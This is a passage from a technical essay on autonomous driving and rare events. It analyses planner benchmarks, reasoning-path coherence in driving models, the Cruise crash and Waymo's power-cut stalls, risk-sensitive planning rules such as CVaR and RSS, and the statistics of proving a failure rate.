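where d is the deviation divided by the limit. A path 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 therefore scores 6.3 at three seconds. The program takes the best match at each of the two times, averages them, and raises any result below 4 to 4. A harmless but unrated manoeuvre can therefore score the same as driving into an obstacle.

| Entry in the 2025 challenge | Type | Score |
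|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | Small image network | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | Language model | 7.556 |
| DiffusionLTF | Diffusion model | 7.717 |
| HMVLM | Language model | 7.736 |
| UniPlan | Diffusion model | 7.779 |
| Poutine | Language model | 7.986 |

Poutine, a language model, won, but another language model did hardly better than a small network with no language training. Poutine's training also rewarded it directly for its rater feedback score, which may explain part of its lead.

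*nuReasoning* scores a five-second path from 0 to 100 by the formula

collision score × road score × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the human path)

so a collision or leaving the road lowers the whole score. A third benchmark, KITScenes LongTail, contains a thousand scenarios such as road closures, accidents and bad weather. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, give a path 10 for driving like the expert, 7 for the same route at the wrong speed, 4 for a reasonable path that ignores the navigation instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. They deduct up to 2 points for discomfort from the three highest categories.

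| Planner | *nuReasoning* (0–100) | KITScenes (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no language model | 55.65 | 3.29 |
| AutoVLA | 59.05 | 3.13 |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 | 50.45 | 4.69 |
| NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 | – | 5.06 |
| nuVLA, trained on paths only | 64.98 | – |
| nuVLA, trained on paths and reasoning | 73.09 | – |

Alpamayo 1.5 has the lowest score on *nuReasoning* and nearly the highest on KITScenes, probably mainly because every other planner tested on *nuReasoning* had trained on that dataset, while none had trained on KITScenes. Even on *nuReasoning*, Alpamayo's collision score was 90.3, slightly better than UniAD's 88.9. It lost most of its points for driving differently from the human, which isn't necessarily dangerous.

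KITScenes is therefore a fairer test of unfamiliar situations, and its results favour NVIDIA's models. Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better than conventional ones, but AutoVLA, a reasoning model, scored below UniAD, a conventional one. The models also differ in size and training data, so the benchmark can't isolate the benefit of reasoning.

nuVLA provides a more controlled comparison. Training it to explain scenes, decisions and the risks of alternative actions raised its score by 8 points, even though it wrote no explanations while driving. A version that did write them scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for a similar model that didn't, and took 1.7 seconds per decision instead of 0.2. The explanations seem to have helped as training material and not as a way of thinking through a problem on the road. However, nuVLA had trained on similar long-tail scenes,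 so its gain shows better use of rare data more than an ability to handle something new.

### Do the models do what they write?

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the planned path matched the written reasoning. They divided each plan into four steering and acceleration actions. A small language model assigned each written action to the closest category, such as slowing down or steering left, and rules classified the corresponding movement in the path. A scenario counted as fully coherent only if all four written actions matched the path.

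They also built a new path from the written actions using a simple model of vehicle motion, then scored it the same way as the original.

| Model | Fully coherent | Score of planned path | Score of path built from written actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
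| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match. Alpamayo 2 matched 56 per cent of individual actions but matched all four in only 14 per cent of scenarios. For eight of the ten models, following the written actions would have improved the score. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as having a good planner but a bad decoder.

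They think the opposite is true of the Alpamayo models, whose paths were better than their written actions. That may underrate the models' reasoning. Even the human expert's actions scored only 5.93 when the simple motion model carried them out, so converting a path into a few coarse actions loses a lot of detail. This loss can lower the score most for a model that already plans precise paths.

The written reasoning also had little influence on the path. When the researchers hid it from the part of Alpamayo 2 that generates the path, the score went from 5.06 to 5.10. Turning the reasoning into nonsense worsened the score only moderately. An engineer who finds "slow down for the closed lane" in a log therefore can't assume that this was why the car acted as it did, or even that it slowed down.

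All of these tests were open-loop. On a different set of simulated scenarios, the KITScenes score correlated at 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation in that score.

### Recognising the unfamiliar

If a car can't be relied on to reason through a new situation, it could at least detect that the situation is new. A novelty detector might check whether a network's confidence is low, whether several separately trained networks give conflicting outputs, or whether what happens next differs from what a model predicted. If the result crosses a threshold, the car switches to a fallback.

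Confidence is a poor guide because a typical classifier only compares the classes it was trained on. Suppose a network trained only on vehicles and road signs gives an overturned boat a raw score of 8 for "vehicle" and 2 for "sign". The network has no output for "neither", so the usual conversion to probabilities gives "vehicle" 99.8 per cent, even if the boat doesn't look much like one.

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says learned systems tend to be over-confident in situations unlike their training data. A frozen road may be far from anything in that data, so a detector has a reasonable chance of recognizing it as unfamiliar. A damp road lies between the wet and dry roads the system knows, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as one or the other.

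Familiar objects in an unfamiliar relationship are harder still. A person with a hand on a fixed stop sign may be a pedestrian about to cross, in which case the car can go once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round. The person, the pole and the sign are all common, so a detector that checks each object separately would find nothing new.

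Lowering the threshold catches more of these cases but also causes more unnecessary stops. If a car checks once a second and one check in 100,000 is a false alarm, it will stop or call for help unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A thousand cars driving at once would together do so 36 times an hour.

### Handing over when the risk is high

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, present a method called SAGE that combines novelty with predicted danger. Several models forecast what will happen next, and the program calculates

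F = β × predicted chance of a safety violation + (1 − β) × uncertainty

where β sets the balance between the two. It also measures how far the models' last forecast was from what actually happened. Larger errors lower the threshold for F, so the car hands over control sooner in situations the models predict badly. The policy then learns from what the expert did.

The researchers tested SAGE in simulation on 100 scenarios based on Waymo data, both with and without changes to other vehicles meant to create danger. They compared it with SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and FNI-RL, an earlier method that also predicts danger.

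| Method | Collisions, normal traffic | Collisions, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 21.2% | 43.8% |
| FNI-RL | 12.4% | 29.0% |
| SAGE | 8.8% | 13.2% |

SAGE did much better than the others, but it still collided in 8.8 per cent of normal scenarios, which is far too often for a real road. The "expert" was another trained policy that could take over instantly, so the experiment leaves out the delay and confusion of bringing in a person. Hu and colleagues also show the trained policy handling dangers without the expert. This is evidence of what it learned from the handovers, but it doesn't show how reliably a car would request one.

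SAGE is also vulnerable to confident errors. It averages each model's estimated uncertainty about its own forecast but ignores how much the models disagree. If the models all make different wrong forecasts with low uncertainty, the average stays low. The forecast error can reveal the problem only after the next moment has happened.

### Stopping and asking for help

Slowing down is the simplest fallback, since it gives the car more time and makes any crash less severe. The car can also stop in its lane or pull over. The industry calls the resulting stable, stopped state a "minimal risk condition", but stopping in some places, such as on a railway crossing, is dangerous.

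A driverless car can also contact a remote assistant. Waymo has "fleet response" agents who answer questions from its cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Koopman argues that these assistants are an essential part of the safety system and that robotaxis aren't yet viable without them outside tightly limited conditions. For remote assistance to work, the car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the situation, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes that the car can't correct.

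This argument is convincing for slow problems, such as a confusing road closure, but it applies less to emergencies. Koopman estimates that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a complex scene, and a car at 45 mph covers 200 metres in ten seconds. The car therefore has to deal with a falling cyclist by itself, and the assistant can help only afterwards, if the car waits.

### The Cruise crash

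On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) released a technical investigation by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the investigation's timeline with what Cruise's remote staff had seen.

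| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, with the taxi already moving |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

Cruise had programmed different responses for different collisions. A frontal collision with a person should have led to an emergency stop, but the software classified this one as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over. Just before the impact, the lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, which led the software to place her beside the car. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and didn't need to move, but because of an error in its map, the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place.

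Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The fallback ran as designed, but it relied on a wrong description of what had happened. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying or tracking them. The car finally stopped because of a much cruder signal, the difference in rotation between its wheels. Without that signal, the taxi could have kept going for up to 100 feet.

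Exponent thought a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the pedestrian but would have checked before driving on. Koopman notes that, by Exponent's calculation, the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she landed in its lane. He also argues that after losing track of a pedestrian who had probably been hit, the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving. The staff connected within seconds, so even a short wait might have prevented the dragging. Cruise recalled the software, affecting 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

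### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem. They waited for help when they needed to move. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city.

Waymo's cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day during a large power outage. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

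*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stoppages rather than cars, since one car could stop several times. SFCTA also says that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles at least 63 times. At least three vehicles directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

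Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That is consistent with San Francisco's count, but SFMTA, the city's transport agency, acknowledged that the city's records don't fully show how the cars affected the emergency response.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention this, so it is unclear how many cars were waiting in the queue and how many couldn't reach anyone. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. But the software determined how often the cars asked for help.

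### When many cars need help at once

Rare events can be correlated across a fleet, so a company can't plan its remote assistance as though each car's problems were independent. The average number of assistants it needs at any moment is

cars on the road × requests per car per hour × hours per request

Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help from an assistant once every ten hours. On average, fewer than two assistants would be busy. If the requests are independent, the chance that more than ten cars need help at the same moment is about 1.5 in a million, so a team of ten looks more than adequate.

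Now suppose a power cut makes every car request help after every ten minutes of driving. Keeping them all moving would take about 100 assistants. Ten assistants can answer only 600 requests an hour, enough to keep about 100 cars moving, so nearly 900 would be stopped in the road waiting for an answer.

Stopped cars can also make the problem worse. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately. An earthquake or flood could cause the same kind of blockage on a larger scale, and so could a shared weakness in the software. Every car running the same policy may misjudge the same unusual condition on the same day, while human drivers would make more varied mistakes.

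Koopman recommends planning for extra staff during such surges. That would be expensive for something that happens perhaps once a year, and it wouldn't help cars that had lost their phone connection. Waymo's main technical remedy is to tell its cars about regional outages so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively. If the cars request fewer checks as a result, the queue will be shorter, but people will also have fewer chances to catch mistakes that a car makes with high confidence.

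## Can a motion planner be made to take rare harms into account?

A motion planner can give a rare harm as much weight as its designers want if its predictions include the harm and give it roughly the right probability. Planners that guard against bad outcomes have crashed less in some simulations, though the experiments seldom show how much of the improvement came from the risk rule itself. Strict rules can also make a car so cautious that it hardly moves.

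This kind of planner compares several possible paths while the car is driving. For each path, it predicts how the surrounding traffic might move and how much delay, discomfort or harm would result. Because the predictions are uncertain, it needs a rule for when to accept a small, certain delay rather than take a path that is probably fine but could cause harm. The rule is separate from training, so it can compensate if a learned policy implicitly gives rare harms too little weight.

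### Four rules and a parked van

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van. If it keeps its speed, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that it hits someone stepping out, which carries a penalty of 1,000. Otherwise there is no penalty. Slowing down prevents the collision but always carries a penalty of 2 for lost time. These numbers are illustrative.

The simplest rule is to choose the path with the lowest expected cost:

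expected cost = sum of (probability × cost) over all predicted outcomes

The planner weights the collision's harm only by its probability, so keeping speed has an expected cost of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. This is less than 2, so the car keeps its speed.

With a chance constraint, the planner picks the cheapest path that satisfies

P(the car hits something or leaves the safe area) ≤ δ

where the designer chooses the limit δ. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, used this rule to steer vehicles round obstacles when their exact position is uncertain. With a limit of 1 per cent, the car may pass the van at speed. If the planner otherwise counts only delay, it will do so, and it would do the same if the collision cost a million.

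Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst given fraction of outcomes. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to minimise it for investment portfolios. If α is the fraction, their formula is

CVaR = min over a of [a + E(max(cost − a, 0)) / α]

At the van, the minimum for the worst 5 per cent of outcomes is at a = 0, where the value is 0.001 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 20. This is more than 2, so the car slows down.

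The common description of CVaR as the average cost in cases at or above a cut-off, here the 95th percentile, is wrong in this example. The 95th percentile is 0 and every outcome costs at least 0, so that average includes every outcome and equals the ordinary average of 1. The 1999 paper assumed a smooth distribution of losses, which rules out such cases. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the method to models with a finite number of scenarios, which many planners use to represent the future.

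The last rule is to prepare for the worst case within stated assumptions. The best-known version for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't be sure of avoiding every crash, since the cars around it could all swerve into it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

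The car slows down at the van if the planner's assumptions include someone stepping out, because the worst case at full speed then carries a penalty of 1,000, however unlikely it is. Otherwise, the worst case carries no penalty and the car keeps its speed.

The next table shows how a more severe collision and an error in the predicted risk affect each rule. Each cell gives the planner's penalty for keeping speed. The penalty for slowing is always 2, and the worst-case row assumes that someone may step out.

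| Rule | Original example | Collision costs 10,000 | Predictor understates risk tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | 1, keeps speed | 10, slows | 0.1, keeps speed |
| 1% chance constraint | 0.1%, keeps speed | 0.1%, keeps speed | 0.01%, keeps speed |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 20, slows | 200, slows | 2, no preference |
| Worst case | 1,000, slows | 10,000, slows | 1,000, slows |

A chance constraint is an explicit probability threshold, so Barrington's objection to ignoring small probabilities applies to every risk below the limit. Designers can partly address this objection by setting different limits for different failures. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small passenger aircraft with a 1 per cent limit on the probability of failing to follow its itinerary, but a 0.0001 per cent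 limit on the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

CVaR is designed to give the tail more weight than expected cost does. When the probability of a collision is below 5 per cent, averaging over the worst 5 per cent of outcomes multiplies the collision's expected cost by 20 but leaves the certain cost of slowing unchanged. The car therefore slows for any collision risk above one in 10,000, compared with one in 500 under expected cost. Once the probability reaches 5 per cent, CVaR stays at 1,000, so a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone gets the same score as a certainty.

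### How RSS sets a following distance

RSS is easiest to see with two cars in one lane. The rear car must leave enough room to stop if the front car brakes hard without warning. Let v be the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate, at a rate of up to A. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. The minimum safe distance is

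vρ + Aρ²/2 + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car travels while stopping.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, A = 2, b = 5 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The rear car then needs a gap of about 29 metres. If it always keeps that gap, or brakes as required as soon as the gap becomes too small, it can't hit the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof of this for cars following one another.

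The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than B. A front car that runs into a fallen load can stop far more abruptly than any brakes could stop it, and a gap of 29 metres may then be too short. To be safe even if the front car stopped instantly, the rear car would need about 54 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high value of B makes driving extremely defensive and prevents a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set such values, so that the choice of which rare events to ignore would at least be made publicly.

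### When the predictor is wrong

A chance constraint and CVaR both rely on the predictor's probabilities. If the predictor estimates the risk at the van as 0.01 per cent when it is really 0.1 per cent, CVaR falls from 20 to 2 and the reason to slow disappears. The same error would defeat a tighter chance constraint. With a limit of 0.05 per cent, the car should slow, but the planner would allow it to pass at speed.

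To allow for a predictor that understates risk, the designer could average cost over only the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. This average, the conditional value at risk (CVaR), would then be 10 even with the understated risk, and the car would slow. But where the predictor was accurate, the car would also slow for risks as low as one in 50,000, accepting a cost of 2 to avoid an expected cost of 0.02.

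Sampling can cause errors even when the predictor's probabilities are right. Many planners draw a limited number of possible futures and treat them as the full range. If the planner draws 100 futures at the van, the chance that none includes the collision is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If none does, the estimated CVaR is 0. If exactly one does, the worst five futures average 200. The estimates average out to the correct value of 20, but no single estimate is close to it. A car that drew new futures each time it replanned could keep its speed most of the time and occasionally brake for no visible reason.

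*A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) demonstrated this problem with a simulated car. The car had to reach a goal 8 metres away, with a wall 4 metres beyond it. During each one-second step, the brakes had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing permanently. The researchers capped the chance of hitting the wall at one in a million and had the planner sample 100 possible futures.

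In a typical run with ordinary sampling, none of the futures included a brake failure, so the planner had the car drive fast and brake late. The true chance of hitting the wall was about 0.5 per cent, 5,000 times the limit of one in a million. The researchers then used importance sampling to draw brake failures much more often than they really happened. The car now took nine seconds to reach the goal, slowly enough for friction to stop it if the brakes failed, and the true risk fell to about the limit. With a looser limit of 1 per cent, the car took six seconds.

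This worked because the researchers knew that brakes could fail and how often. Importance sampling can't help with a danger missing from the model, because it can only draw more often the events that the model includes.

*Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) notes that CVaR computed from predicted futures doesn't certify that a path is safe, and corrects the predictions using what actually happened in past cases. The general technique, conformal calibration, measures how often and by how much predictions were too optimistic, then adds a safety margin large enough to cover most of those errors. In its standard form, it needs about a million past cases for a guarantee at one in a million, and proportionally more for rarer targets. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the margin may still be too small for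 an unusual kind of scene.

### A limit for each moment or for the whole trip

A small risk adds up when a car takes it repeatedly. Passing a van at speed with a 0.1 per cent risk of collision is well within a limit of 1 per cent per pass, but a car that does this 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision.

Realistic limits would be far lower. A car that made one independent plan every 100 metres would need a limit of about one in 8 million per plan to match the US human average of 829,000 kilometres between police-recorded crashes. It is hard to check whether a predictor is accurate at probabilities that small.

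Designers can instead set a limit for a whole plan and divide it among the steps. This relies on Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the chances at each step:

P(failure at any step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + P(failure at step 2) + …

If a plan has 100 steps and an overall risk limit of 0.2 per cent, limiting each step to 0.002 per cent guarantees that the whole plan stays within the limit. But this is often too strict. If nearly all the risk comes when the car passes the van, that step's risk of 0.1 per cent is 50 times its share, even though the plan's total risk is only about half the limit. Ono and colleagues solved this by letting the planner divide up the risk, so that it can allow most of it at the van and almost none on empty road.

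Even a limit on the risk of a whole plan covers only the time the planner looks ahead, which in driving is often a few seconds. The car then makes a new plan with a new risk allowance. A designer who wants to limit risk over a whole journey has to keep track of the risk the car has already taken.

### Too much caution

Mathematical guarantees often make a planner more cautious than its designers required. Blackmore and colleagues compared two ways of planning an airliner's flight through turbulence so that its risk of leaving the permitted altitude range stayed below 10 per cent. One method required the plan to succeed in all 1,439 sampled futures. This kept the true risk at about 0.05 per cent, almost 200 times lower than necessary, and used about an eighth more fuel than the other method.

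The other method let the plan fail in up to 10 per cent of samples. With 200 samples, the true risk of failure averaged 10.7 per cent, slightly over the limit. An estimate like this can understate the risk, while a guarantee may protect against much more than necessary.

Sometimes no path satisfies the CVaR limit. In fog, for example, a planner might be unable to rule out a collision even if the car brakes. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses this by letting the planner exceed the limit with a penalty. This keeps the car controllable, but the weight given to a rare harm then depends partly on the penalty the designer sets.

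### Tests in driving simulators

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that uses conditional value at risk (CVaR). A generative model produces ten possible futures for the surrounding traffic. At ten moments over the next five seconds, the planner calculates how far the car would intrude on a minimum safety distance, and penalises the average over the worst 10 per cent of futures, which in this case is the single worst one.

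The researchers ran each planner on 100 scenarios from each of two public datasets. A run counted as a success if the car neither collided nor left its route.

| Planner | Success, Waymo data | Success, Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 60% | 82% |
| GameFormer | 45% | 92% |
| DIPP, plans for one predicted future | 67% | 93% |
| Meng and colleagues | 96% | 92% |
| Same, with no learned predictions of traffic | 91% | – |
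| Same, with no initial plan from the network | 66% | – |

The planner did far better than the others on the Waymo data but had no advantage on Argoverse 2. Even the Waymo result is weak evidence for CVaR. When the researchers replaced the learned predictions with the assumption that other road users would keep their speed and rate of turn, the planner still succeeded in 91 per cent of scenarios. The sampled futures and the CVaR rule applied to them therefore seem to account for only about five of the 29 percentage points by which it beat DIPP. The initial plan mattered much more. The researchers also didn't test the same planner with an ordinary average in place of CVaR.

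With only ten futures, the planner would miss the collision at the van 99 per cent of the time. Meng and colleagues argue that a small sample is enough because vehicles have only a few plausible paths, and doubling the number of futures didn't improve the results. A small sample may be enough for ordinary traffic, but 100 scenarios can't show whether it is enough for rare events. The other road users also replayed their recorded movements. The penalty depends on distance, not speed, so it doesn't distinguish a slow scrape from a fatal impact.

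A simpler approach is to require a minimum gap. In *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a program that adjusts the paths produced by an existing learned planner, VAD, without changing the planner itself. The program rejects any path that would bring the car too close to the predicted position of another road user. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97 and average route completion rose from 56 to 72 per cent, so collisions relative to distance covered fell by roughly a third. The car was both safer and less likely to get stuck, which shows that checking a learned planner's paths doesn't have to make the car drive too cautiously. But 97 collisions in 220 routes is still a very poor record, and a required gap can't protect anyone whose position the car predicts wrongly.

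### Teaching a policy to respect a limit

Developers can also build a limit into reinforcement learning, so that the policy learns to satisfy it without comparing paths on the road. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy maximises its expected reward R while keeping its expected safety cost C, such as the average number of collisions per trip, below a limit d. The usual method, which *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) sets out for driving, looks for a policy that minimises

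−R + λ × (C − d)

where λ is a price on safety costs that changes during training. It rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it. Developers therefore choose how much harm is acceptable instead of guessing how large a penalty will prevent it, which was a weakness of many hand-written rewards.

However, C is an average over all the driving in the simulator. Suppose the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips and a fallen motorcyclist appears in one trip in a million. A policy that hits the motorcyclist every time uses only a thousandth of that limit. The constraint therefore does little to correct this failure unless developers simulate the scene more often or set a separate limit for it.

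Ono and colleagues object that limiting an expected cost doesn't strictly limit the probability of failure. That is true of costs in general, but not when the cost is the number of collisions, because the chance of at least one collision can't exceed the expected number. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises the more practical objection that limiting the total cost of a trip doesn't make each moment of it safe.

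Some researchers apply safety limits to individual states. Wang and Wang (2024), in *Safe Autonomous Driving with Latent Dynamics and State-Wise Constraints*, trained a policy in the CARLA driving simulator to avoid situations that a second network predicts are unsafe. Much of the training takes place in a learned model of the simulator, which reduces the number of violations in CARLA itself. But the network learns what is unsafe from examples, so it may fail to recognise a danger that seldom appears in them.

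Constrained training can also produce driving policies that are too cautious or too reckless. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rules about the order of events to PPO, a standard learning method. The best version had a collision rate of 0.143, 45 per cent below that of PPO alone. One competing safe-learning method survived for 9,460 steps by barely moving, so survival time alone is a misleading measure of performance. Another, designed to block unsafe actions, drove fast and crashed after an average of 93 steps, with only 7 per cent of the route completed.

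Adjusting the penalty weight λ during training can make training unstable. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) compared two methods that do this with an alternative. When the policies broke the safety limit, λ rose quickly and made the training updates too large, so performance swung back and forth. The resulting policies also behaved erratically in vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which connect a real vehicle to simulated traffic. For one method, starting with a higher λ made the car follow its intended path less well in some scenarios without making it much safer. Each policy came from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

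Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning changes what the policy maximises instead of adding a limit. An ordinary policy picks the action with the highest expected reward. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains several networks to predict the range of rewards an action might bring, then picks the action with the best average over the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). *RiSE-Drive* (2026) applies a similar idea to complete paths, ranking them by their average result, their CVaR, and how much their results vary across predicted futures.

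These methods depend most on the part of the distribution where they have the least data. Averaging over the worst predicted outcomes can't help with a danger that the simulator never produced, although disagreement between the networks may reveal that their predictions are unreliable.

### What deployed cars use

Companies disclose little about how their planners weigh rare harms on public roads. Waymo and PlusAI describe path-checking layers, but an outsider can't tell from these descriptions alone how much risk the companies accept. RSS began as a proposal to regulators and the industry, so the 2017 paper isn't evidence of how any car on the road behaves.

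Uber's Tempe car had a rule that delayed emergency braking by one second, which the crash investigation made public. The rule had no stated probability or cost, but it still set the balance between unnecessary braking and the risk of hitting someone.

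## How can a failure rate be measured when failures are so rare?

Developers can drive enough miles to count failures. They can also simulate dangerous events more often than they occur on the road and correct for the difference, or count near misses instead of crashes. Mileage is the most direct evidence. Waymo has now driven enough miles to show that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but not enough to settle the comparison for deaths. Crash totals also can't show how a car behaves in a particular rare situation.

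### What a clean record proves

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a death, and each mile carries the same small chance r of one. The probability of such a clean record is about exp(−rn), by the same formula as for a danger missing from a dataset. If r were 3/n, that would be exp(−3), or about 5 per cent, and any higher rate would make the clean record even less likely. With 95 per cent confidence, then,

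r < 3/n

In *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it matches the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing that the fleet matches the injury rate would take 3.9 million miles without an injury.

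All this would show only that the car is no worse than people. A developer would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the car's death rate is 20 per cent lower. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect, roughly 580 million for a car that was 80 per cent safer. The human death rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, but Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, put it at 1.26 for 2023.

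### Why each software update weakens the evidence

The formula holds only if the car and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose a company updates its software every 20 million miles and counts only the current version's driving. If there are no deaths in those miles, the company can show only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Combining the miles from all versions gives a much lower limit, but it is valid only if no update made the car worse. A retrained network may lose its ability to handle a rare situation, and the miles driven since the update would probably not include that situation.

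An assessor can give old evidence partial weight instead of keeping or discarding all of it. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. Their assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. On cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count for about 120 summer ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. They have yet to extend the method to software changes, where that doubt may be harder to quantify.

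Developers also have evidence of a car's safety besides its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raises this objection to Kalra and Paddock's approach, arguing that nobody would put a car on the road without earlier reasons to trust it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road miles with evidence from design and verification, so the conclusion depends on how good that earlier evidence was.

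### Importance sampling

Simulators can cover more distance than a fleet, but most of that distance is wasted if they only reproduce ordinary driving. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the car under test crashes in 10 per cent of those cut-ins but never at other times. Its crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. Measuring that rate to within 30 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence, requires about 30 crashes, which would take about 3 million simulated trips.

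With importance sampling, the engineer makes cut-ins happen on half of the trips and gives each crash the weight

real probability / simulated probability = 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002

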